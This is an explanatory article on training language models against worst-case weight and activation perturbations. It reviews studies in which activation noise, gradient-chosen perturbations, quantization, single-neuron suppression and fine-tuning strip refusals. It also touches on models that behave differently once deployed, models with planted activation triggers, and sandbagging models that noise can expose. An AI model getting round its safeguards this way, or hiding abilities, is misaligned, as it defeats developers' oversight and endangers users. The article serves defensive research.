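# Training language models against worst-case changes to their weights and activations

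## What does it mean to disturb a model on purpose during training?

Training under perturbation is a family of methods for making a model's good behaviour less fragile. During training, a developer slightly changes the model's internal numbers in the direction that does the most damage, then updates the model to behave well despite the change. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where researchers altered the input images instead. Researchers now apply it to chat models, mostly to protect their refusal of requests for help with weapons, fraud or other harm. Some apply it to honesty, meaning that the model's statements match what it represents as true, even if that is wrong.

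People use the same mathematics for quite different purposes. This is partly why it is hard to tell whether such training makes refusal and honesty more robust, how much computing it requires, and how much it reduces a model's ordinary ability.

### What there is to disturb

A language model is a long calculation that turns a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers learned during training that then stay the same from one conversation to the next. A model usually has billions of weights, together written θ. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation for a given input, so they change with every prompt.

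The calculation passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. This description goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which is about the transformer, the design behind most current language models. *Talking Heads* traced how an early layer writes a feature into a small part of the stream and a later layer reads it out. A change to the stream partway up the stack therefore reaches the layers above it, which makes the stream a natural place to disturb the model.

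The loss measures how badly the model does on some examples. For plain text prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a small step against it. A small step along the gradient instead makes the model worse as fast as possible, so a developer who can train a model can also use the gradient to damage it.

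Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means that they continue training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. The version that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used pushes the model toward a harmless reply and away from a harmful reply to the same request. Preference training starts from pairs of answers in which a judge has marked one as better. It used to need a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both with a single loss, known as DPO:

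$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer to a prompt, y_l is the rejected one, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. The score s(y) is the logarithm of the ratio π_θ(y)/π_ref(y), where π_θ(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y and π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy made before preference training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start, the model and the copy agree, so both scores are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. When the preferred answers are refusals of harmful requests, or truthful statements, DPO is an alignment loss, meaning one that is low when the model behaves as its developer intends.

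### The two-level objective

Ordinary training looks for weights at which the loss is low. Training under perturbation looks for weights at which the loss is low even at the worst point nearby:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

The inner maximum in the formula is the highest alignment loss that a perturbation δ, no larger than the radius ρ, can cause while θ is held fixed. Training then changes θ to lower this maximum. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, start from this inner maximum, with DPO as one choice of loss. Earlier work on brittle alignment mostly took the worst case over the preference data, to allow for wrong labels or unfamiliar topics. Yang and colleagues argue that guarding against problems in the data is not enough, because even minor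 noise in the data can have a large effect on behaviour where the loss rises steeply around θ.

The min-max form is much older than language models. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) brought it to neural networks from robust optimisation, and traces that field's use of such problems to the statistician Abraham Wald. The paper treats the inner maximisation as the problem of attacking a network and the outer minimisation as the problem of defending it. The form is attractive because it offers a guarantee that if the highest loss within the permitted set is low, no permitted perturbation makes the model fail.

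In practice nobody computes that highest loss. The loss has many local maxima, and developers search for a high one by taking one or a few gradient steps. Mądry and colleagues checked how much such a search misses by restarting it from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and the maxima it found had very similar losses. This suggests that the search misses little on small images, but doesn't show that the same holds for billions of weights. A good search also doesn't ensure a good defence. Against the strongest attacks they tested, their networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

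### Inputs, activations or weights

The objective changes with the place where the developer adds δ. For inputs, each example x has a perturbation of its own:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x + \delta), y)\right]$$

This works for pixels but is harder with words, because you can't add 0.01 to a word. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025) therefore replaces the small ball around x with a set of adversarial prompts generated from x. The inner step picks the prompt that produces the worst answers.

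Activations are continuous numbers again. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a lower part f, which turns the input into activations, and an upper part g, which turns those activations into an output. The perturbation goes in between:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i), y_i)$$

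Some of the resulting internal states could never arise from real text, so the search is wider than a search over prompts. It may waste effort on those states, but it may also find a real failure whose triggering prompt nobody has thought of.

With weights, the maximum moves outside the average:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta; x_i, y_i)$$

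When the weights are perturbed, a single δ has to raise the loss across a whole batch of examples and cannot adapt to each one. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) calls the worst case for each example "local" and the worst case for the model "global", and combines the two in a single training method for image classifiers. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged, so a fixed radius is a poor measure of how large a weight perturbation is. The method therefore limits each layer's perturbation to a fraction of the norm of that layer's weights. The best-known weight method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) to improve accuracy on new data, mostly images,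 rather than safety.

In all three formulas the perturbation is untargeted, meaning that it pushes the model away from the good output but not toward any particular bad one. A targeted perturbation pushes the model toward a specific bad output ỹ, such as compliance with a harmful request. The inner step then *minimises* the loss on ỹ, while the outer step still trains the model on the good output.

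### Worst-case and random perturbations

Random noise typically harms a model far less than the most damaging change of the same size. For a small perturbation δ, the change in loss is roughly the dot product of δ and the gradient. If δ has length ρ and points along the gradient, the loss rises by about ρ times the gradient's length. If δ points in a random direction among d weights, the loss is as likely to fall as to rise, and the typical change is smaller by a factor of √d, which is about 55,000 for a model with 3 billion weights.

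The gap between random and worst-case perturbations is smaller in real networks than in this idealised case, but still large. In the image classifier of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a worst-case perturbation clearly raised the loss at 0.5% of the weights' size, while random noise had to be as large as the weights to do so. Training against worst-case perturbations raised accuracy under attack from 52.79% to 55.39%. Training against random ones had almost no effect up to 30% of the weights' size and began to do harm at 60%. Tests of adversarial perturbation therefore need random perturbation of equal size as a control. Casper and colleagues include this control and find that adversarial perturbation usually gives a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance.

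Accidental changes fall between these extremes. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on a laptop or phone, adds a rounding error that is neither chosen to cause harm nor random. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared the real 4-bit error with shuffled and random errors of the same size. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusal), against 45.0% for the original. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya forced the first words of a compliant reply, an automated judge found that the original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%. Shuffled and random errors shifted behaviour by up to several points, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the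 real error reversed the estimated effect, and scaling the error changed behaviour almost in proportion. The gradient approximation predicts both results for a fixed direction that happens to lie partly along the slope.

### Three purposes

Some developers want a model's safeguards to survive deliberate editing, because anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune its refusals away. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an adversary with full access to the weights but limited compute, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. It excludes adversaries who could spend a large share of the compute used for the original training, since they could build an unprotected model of their own. Hundreds of steps can move the weights well outside a small ball around θ, so the method replaces θ + δ with the weights that a simulated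 attack produces. The safeguard succeeds only if safety stays high after every strong attack that anyone can devise. The model must also remain useful, since otherwise overwriting the weights with noise would count as perfect tamper resistance.

Another aim of disturbing a model during training is to help it survive changes that nobody meant as attacks. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, count harmless fine-tuning that erodes safeguards as accidental tampering, and quantization poses a similar risk. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that compressing the stored activations of earlier tokens also made safety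 behaviour collapse, in some models at 6 bits and in others only at 2. Perplexity, the usual measure of text prediction, did not reveal the collapse.

Training against accidents succeeds if the altered copy behaves like the original under the changes people actually make. It is hard to predict whether such a change will make a model refuse more or less. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused plain harmful requests 21 to 23 points less often when quantized with two common 4-bit methods, while Kaya, using a different method and jailbreak prompts, found that the same model complied less often. More refusal isn't necessarily an improvement, since Kaya's copy also refused more harmless requests. A guarantee over a ball of radius ρ would cover such cases if the rounding error fits inside the ball, but it may be an inefficient way to protect against errors that no adversary chose.

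The remaining purpose is to prepare a model for inputs that its developer failed to foresee, such as new kinds of jailbreak or a hidden trigger planted in the training data. Casper and colleagues perturb activations for this reason, and state that they are not defending against an attacker with access to the activations. The essay *Latent Adversarial Training* applies the same reasoning to deception. A model might behave well in training because it recognises training, and badly once deployed, and the developer may be unable to write an input that the model would mistake for deployment. Perturbing the activations might produce the same internal state without the input. For this purpose, training succeeds if the model behaves better on real inputs of kinds that were not used in training, whether or not it resists the perturbations themselves. A model could meet that standard and still be easy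 to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests.

### Perturbation as a test and as a training signal

A developer can run the same inner search without training on the result. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, the speaker compares this to the factor of safety in construction, where engineers design a building to withstand perhaps five times its maximum expected load. A model that still refuses under moderate internal damage would have a similar margin. Hossain and colleagues test models this way. For each pairing of model and attack, they try 40 configurations and report the one that makes the model most harmful while lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They set this limit because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but give a criminal little practical help.

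As a training signal, the perturbation feeds into the next update of the weights. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) offers a compact example. The method computes the gradient g_h of the loss on harmful examples, takes one small step that makes the model better at producing them, and computes the gradient again there, giving g̃_h. The update combines the two with g_s, the gradient from ordinary safety training:

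$$g_{\text{final}} = g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde{g}_h)$$

The difference is large where a small harmful step would make quick progress. Adding it to the training loss steers the weights toward regions where such a step achieves little, and λ sets how much this term counts relative to the safety data.

The two uses support different conclusions. A test can prove that a damaging perturbation exists by finding one, but finding none may only mean that the search was poor. After training, the model may also have learned to withstand one particular search and little else, so Tamirisa and colleagues evaluate their models against up to 26 adversaries, many of them absent from training. When Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier against standard pixel perturbations, most of the resulting versions were less robust than before to 18 other kinds of attack.

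## How easily do small internal changes break a model's safeguards?

A chat model that refuses every harmful request in a test can still comply after a small change to its internal activations. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* by disturbing the activations of ordinary models as the models wrote their replies. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack.

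### Disturbing one layer at a time

The basic version of the attack uses random noise. At one layer, Gu and colleagues drew a random vector δ with as many entries as the activation vector h, rescaled it to match h, and added it:

$$h' = h + \delta', \qquad \delta' = \mu(h) + \sigma(h)\,\frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's entries. Without the rescaling, the model's text could become incoherent. A vector's length depends only on the number, mean and standard deviation of its entries, so δ′ is exactly as long as h, and the layers above receive as much noise as signal. Gu and colleagues understate the size of such shifts when they describe them as minor. When noise is added at every generated token, its effect also builds up over the reply, because each new token depends on earlier tokens that the noise has already affected.

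Gu and colleagues tried this on 12 open-weight models, including base and chat versions of Llama and Qwen and four reasoning models. They gave each model 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, once for every layer, and another language model judged the 43,200 replies. Without noise, the chat models fulfilled almost none of the requests. For four models, they also took the direction from the gradient of the loss on a compliant opening.

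| Model | Random noise, worst layer | Random noise, any layer | Gradient, worst layer | Gradient, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 55% | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, chat | 45% | 89% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69% | 99% | 64% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 41% | 96% | 82% | 99% |

The "any layer" columns make the attack look stronger than it is, because they count a request if the attack worked on at least one layer. If each of 32 layers had an independent 10% chance of success, the attack would succeed on 97% of requests. The "worst layer" columns are fairer, and in the two chat models the gradient raised that rate from under half to about three quarters or more. But the attack needs a good direction. When Gu and colleagues computed the gradient from a refusal instead of a compliant opening, success at the worst layer of the Qwen chat model fell to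 28%, below the rate for random noise.

They also combined random noise with GCG, an automated search for jailbreak prompts. On the Llama-3.1-8B chat model, the combination raised the success rate to 93%, from 14% with GCG alone. But noise alone had reached 96% on this model when a success at any layer counted, so this result is weak evidence that the two attacks strengthen each other.

Gu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT), which uses random perturbations despite its name. They collected 4,862 cases in which noise had turned a safe reply into an unsafe one, and kept 40% for testing. For 20 training steps, they added noise at the layers where a model had failed and trained it to give its original safe reply anyway. They then averaged the old and new weights, choosing a weighting that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning,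 within 5 percentage points of the original.

LAPT lowered the success rate at the worst layer from 60% to 28% in the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B and from 36% to 13% in the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 35% to 30%. The three models lost between one and four points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These success rates were measured with the same kind of noise used in training, so they don't show whether the models would resist a change in a deliberately chosen direction.

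The most vulnerable layer also changed after training, from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen and from 17 to 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, conclude that the most vulnerable layer is an unstable property of a model. This is a problem for defences that patch particular layers. They also found that the same requests tend to be vulnerable at every layer, which suggests that much of the weakness isn't specific to any one layer.

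### Random noise and the safety basin

Noise as large as the activation is a crude test. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used weaker noise in *Aligned but Fragile* and also measured how much it damaged ordinary text prediction. They cite *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) among earlier evidence that disturbing activations weakens refusals.

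Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct harmful requests from HarmBench and scored the replies with HarmBench's classifier, the safety model Llama Guard 3, and a check for whether a reply opens with a refusal phrase. The table gives the attack success rate under each scoring method, along with perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text.

| Noise | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal-phrase check |
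|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weights, weakest | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weights, strongest | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activations, weakest | 9.6 | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Activations, 10% of their standard deviation | 15.9 | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activations, strongest | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Weak noise made the model slightly less safe and slightly worse at predicting text. The three scores diverged under the strongest activation noise. Llama Guard 3 flagged 62.7% of replies, while the HarmBench classifier flagged only 23.3%, fewer than at the next-weaker noise level. By then, perplexity had nearly tripled. Many of those replies were probably neither refusals nor useful to a criminal, so checking only for refusal phrases can overstate the danger of noise.

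*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of weight noise, found a much sharper pattern. The researchers tested two Llama chat models, Mistral and Vicuna, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved all of a model's weights along a random direction, in proportion to the norm of each layer, and sent the altered model 80 AdvBench requests at each step. Each model stayed about as safe as before within a region around its trained weights, which they named the "safety basin", but its refusals collapsed almost at once outside that region. Ordinary ability, by contrast, was highest at the trained weights and declined gradually.

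They turned the basin into a score called VISAGE:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \in (-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100 - \text{ASR}(\alpha)\big]$$

ASR(α) is the attack success rate, in percent, after a move of α times the weights' norm. Without noise, each of the four models fulfilled at most 2.5% of AdvBench's 520 requests, so an ordinary test barely distinguishes them. Llama 3 had the highest VISAGE score, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, and Peng and colleagues report that higher scores were associated with better safety after fine-tuning. They detected refusals by keyword, which could count broken text as a successful attack, but they found that the models still wrote fluently where attack success was high.

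Noise in the weights can also help the defender. Peng and colleagues found that a slight random change to the weights sharply reduced the success of existing jailbreak prompts against Llama 2 and Vicuna, though an attacker could respond by designing prompts against several altered copies at once. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that weight noise can also expose abilities hidden by models that were instructed or trained to underperform.

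### Why refusals survive noise but fail under a chosen change

Whether a model refuses is a yes-or-no outcome that depends on a continuous quantity. Let m be the margin by which the model prefers a refusal to a compliant opening, as a difference in log-probability, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to the numbers under attack. The gradient approximation used earlier for the loss gives the margin after a small perturbation δ:

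$$m(\delta) \approx m + g \cdot \delta$$

The model refuses as long as this margin stays above zero. A perturbation directly against g brings it to zero at a length of m/‖g‖, and a random one must be about √d times longer. Below that length, the margin shifts a little but the model still refuses, so the basin has a flat floor. If most requests have similar margins, their refusals fail at similar noise levels, which makes the basin's walls steep.

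Consistent with this account, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins mainly when they scored whole answers as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe, while measures based on probabilities changed smoothly. They doubt that thresholds fully explain the basins, because inside a basin the wording of an answer often changed considerably while the answer stayed correct.

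The same study compared random and chosen weight changes of equal length in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Chen and colleagues showed with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left Qwen's AdvBench safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. But changes in the worst direction they found ruined the models at the smallest length they plotted.

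However, the worst direction destroyed the model's mathematics, coding and general knowledge along with its safety, leaving it of little use. Fine-tuning on harmful examples was far more selective. Ten steps made Qwen's safety collapse but left its other scores intact. Fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data behaved much like a random direction, and unfamiliar but harmless data fell in between.

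The factor √d also helps explain why activation noise broke so many refusals in Gu and colleagues' experiments. The factor is in the tens of thousands for a model's weights, but only 64 for an activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 entries. On this rough estimate, random noise as long as the activation vector does as much damage as a deliberately chosen change 1/64 as long.

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, tested much smaller activation changes, with random changes from the same range as a control. They used chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and limited each entry of the perturbation to 0.5% of the largest entry in the prompt's activations. Perturbations chosen to produce a compliant opening led to harmful compliance on 3% to 48% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with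 at most 12% for random perturbations. The low end of that range suggests that some ordinary models withstand small chosen changes fairly well.

Jiang and colleagues then built models whose weakness ordinary tests would miss. They trained a copy of each model to refuse as usual, but to comply when they added one fixed vector, 6% as long as a typical activation, at a middle layer. The copies were at least as safe as the originals on direct harmful requests, and a classifier applied to their undisturbed activations rated both the same. Under small chosen perturbations, the copies complied on 54% to 86% of prompts. They suggest that passing behavioural tests cannot rule out such a model, not that normal training produces one.

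Small, deliberately chosen changes may work partly because safety training makes refusal depend on very little of the network. In *The Geometry of Refusal*, Ratnakar (2026) concludes that current methods create a steerable "safety axis". In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi got past refusals in seven models by suppressing one neuron in each. Attackers who can also fine-tune the model have an even easier task. All 21 open-weight models that Hossain and colleagues tested scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under their worst attack, where scores range from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly a reply fulfils a harmful request.

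### Do internal attacks predict failures on unseen prompts?

Most people can only send a model prompts, so internal fragility matters for them only if it goes together with fragility to prompts the developer did not foresee. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether the two go together in models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge.

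They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model released by Tamirisa and colleagues, for a total of 65. They evaluated the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which the original model scored 70% and guessing gives 25%.

Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on every model. Five used only the prompt. Two perturbed activations, either in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, or in later layers. One pruned the model by deleting its least important weights, one fine-tuned it on unrelated harmless text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers. None of the unlearning methods trained models against the prompt attacks, so those attacks could stand in for ones that a developer fails to foresee.

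The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied another prompt attack, which only the team members affiliated with the institute could see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly dependable upper estimate of what prompts can extract. It also takes little compute, needing at most a few dozen training steps, while some prompt searches ran the model thousands of times.

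The estimate is also very loose. After representation rerouting, the unlearning method with the best balance of forgetting and retained ability, a model scored 26%. The best prompt attack raised this to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A single update on non-hazardous biology papers raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. An attack that nearly always succeeds gives a safe upper bound, but developers can't use it to judge which of two models will hold out longer against prompts.

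Milder forms of tampering are more informative about a model's vulnerability to prompt attacks. Across the 65 models, activation attacks, pruning and harmless fine-tuning all tended to succeed where prompt attacks succeeded. The correlations were weaker for the institute's attack, the most independent test, where pruning and harmless fine-tuning still showed a clear correlation but activation attacks did not.

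Che and colleagues also used regression to predict how badly each model would do under its worst prompt attack. With four other prompt attacks as predictors, the predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.77. When the four predictors could include tampering attacks, the correlation was 0.83. This raises the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain. Prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so a known prompt attack is usually a better guide to an unknown one than tampering is.

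Even these figures may not carry over to other models. All 65 models were derived from the same Llama model, and versions saved from the same training run resemble each other, so there are far fewer than 65 independent data points. Che and colleagues therefore do not treat their p-values as formal tests. For a different biology test from the institute, the results of most tampering attacks added little to what the WMDP-Bio score already predicted.

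The evidence on refusals is more limited. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine Llama-3-8B chat models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between the success of tampering and the success of single-prompt attacks. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of a proprietary multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs.

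A correlation across models also doesn't show that training against internal attacks would protect a model from prompt attacks. The unlearning experiment allows one small comparison, because Che and colleagues ran a method called RMU with and without adversarial training on activations. The best prompt attack recovered 8 points without the adversarial training and 7 with it, while the best tampering attack recovered 31 without it and 32 with it.

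## How does training find the most damaging nearby weights?

Finding the worst weights within a radius ρ of θ is a search over billions of dimensions, and training would have to repeat it at every update. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) replaces the search with one step that has a simple formula. By the gradient approximation used earlier, a perturbation δ raises the loss by about g · δ, where g is the gradient at θ. This rise is largest when δ points along the gradient and is as long as the radius allows, so the worst perturbation is

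$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

SAM then computes a second gradient at θ + δ\*, returns to the original weights, and applies that gradient there, with learning rate η:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta^*)$$

The perturbation depends on θ, so the exact gradient of the perturbed loss also includes a term with second derivatives. Foret and colleagues left this term out of the update to save computation, and were surprised to find in an initial experiment that including it made results worse. Even without it, each update needs two gradient computations instead of one.

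Foret and colleagues also proved that, with high probability and under some technical conditions, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within radius ρ plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ. In their best setup for one wide network, SAM cut the error on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 16.1% to 12.8%. The runs without SAM could train for twice as many passes through the data, so SAM's extra computation alone does not explain the gain. A radius of 0.05 worked well on most of their image tasks.

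### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its loss is ½(100a² + b²), which rises more steeply from its minimum along a than along b. At a = 0.03 and b = 4, the gradient (100a, b) is (3, 4), which has length 5. A perturbation of length ρ = 0.1 along the gradient is 0.1 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.06, 0.08). It moves the weights to (0.09, 4.08), where the gradient is (9, 4.08).

SAM therefore pushes a toward zero three times as hard as ordinary training does, but pushes b only 2% harder. Ordinary training mainly changes b because almost all of the current loss comes from it, whereas SAM mainly changes a, where a small disturbance would increase the loss most.

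### What the worst case penalises

A more exact approximation also includes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the gradient changes as the weights move. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature of the loss in the most sharply curved direction. Yang and colleagues use the resulting formula to explain their method ShaPO, which perturbs only the weights most relevant to safety:

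$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \rho\,\|g\| + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}$$

The term 𝓛(θ) is the ordinary loss. The term ρ‖g‖ penalises slope, because on a slope even a tiny change in the weights can raise the loss. The last term penalises curvature, which matters even at a minimum, where the slope is zero. To second order, the right-hand side is an upper limit on the left rather than an exact value, because the steepest slope and the sharpest curvature may lie in different directions. In the worked example, the formula gives a rise of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, while the true worst rise within the radius is about 0.86.

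Two minima can have the same ordinary loss but different curvatures, say 1 and 100. At ρ = 0.1, the worst-case rise in loss is 0.005 at the flat minimum and 0.5 at the sharp one, so training on the worst case favours the flat one.

SAM penalises curvature only indirectly. For small ρ, its gradient is roughly g + ρHg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss and H is the Hessian. This is also the gradient of the loss plus ρ‖g‖, so SAM mostly lowers the slope, and curvature enters only along the direction of the gradient. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so it gives no direction in which to perturb the weights. In practice, training uses small batches, and the gradient of a single batch is rarely zero.

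These formulas describe SAM's objective but don't fully explain why it improves accuracy. In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) trained a small image classifier with direct penalties on its curvature, using either λ_max or the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues. Both versions were less accurate than SAM. When they replaced SAM's perturbation with a random one of the same length, the result was similar to ordinary training. The perturbation's direction therefore matters, but they think an important part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

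### Related ways to smooth the loss

Several older techniques also flatten the loss around the trained weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, wrote four of them in a common form:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Random smoothing:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta) \\
\text{Gradient penalty:} \quad & \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\| \\
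\text{Curvature penalty:} \quad & \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \gamma\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta + \mu v) - \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\| \\
\text{Weight averaging:} \quad & \bar\theta \leftarrow (n\bar\theta + \theta)/(n+1)
\end{aligned}$$

Random smoothing adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to the weights and trains on the average loss. The slope cancels out in the average, which leaves a penalty of ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. This method needs only one gradient per update, so it takes less compute than SAM, but in a large model a random perturbation moves the weights very little along the few directions in which the loss is steep.

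The gradient penalty explicitly includes the slope term that SAM approximates. It doesn't really save computation, because training has to differentiate the length of a gradient, which requires the second derivatives that SAM avoids. The curvature penalty compares the gradient at θ with the gradient a short distance μ away in the direction of v, the unit vector along the gradient at θ. In the worked example with μ = 0.1, the two gradients are (3, 4) and (9, 4.08), so the penalty is about 6γ. This method also has to differentiate through gradients.

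Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights from n earlier points in training. It adds almost no computation, less than any of the other three methods. Fan and colleagues found that all four made unlearning harder to reverse, though SAM did best overall.

Random perturbation is a more natural choice when the expected damage is random. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers for analog chips, which store weights with slight errors. Under the strongest noise in the main test, a classifier with ordinary training labeled 47.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. Training with the same level of noise raised this to 59.4%, and training with slightly stronger noise raised it to 61.4%. However, accuracy when the chip made no errors fell from 79.3% to 77.1%.

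SAM beat every version of random training when the noise was weak, but did poorly when it was strong. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the poor results to vanishing gradients. A large perturbation can land where the loss is nearly flat, which makes the second gradient too small to be much use in training. Increasing the perturbation gradually during training reduced the problem.

### Perturbing weights and inputs together

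Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) appeared a few months before SAM, as a remedy for overfitting in adversarial training on images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* describes a classifier that, after 200 passes through CIFAR-10, resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of its test images. As this gap widened during training, the loss also became sharper around the weights. The researchers therefore perturbed the weights w by v as well as perturbing each image x_i:

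$$\min_w \max_{v} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_{w+v}(x_i'), y_i)$$

Each update begins with ten gradient steps that turn every image in the batch into an adversarial one. One more gradient step finds the weight perturbation v that most raises the average loss on those altered images. Training then computes the gradient with both perturbations in place, updates the weights and removes v.

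AWP limits the change to each layer's weights to a fraction γ of their norm. This allows for rescaling and for differences in typical weight size between layers, since a single fixed limit could overwhelm one layer and hardly affect another. Values of γ between 0.001 and 0.005 worked well. The loss was flattest at 0.02, but robustness fell on both training and test images, so a flatter loss is not always better.

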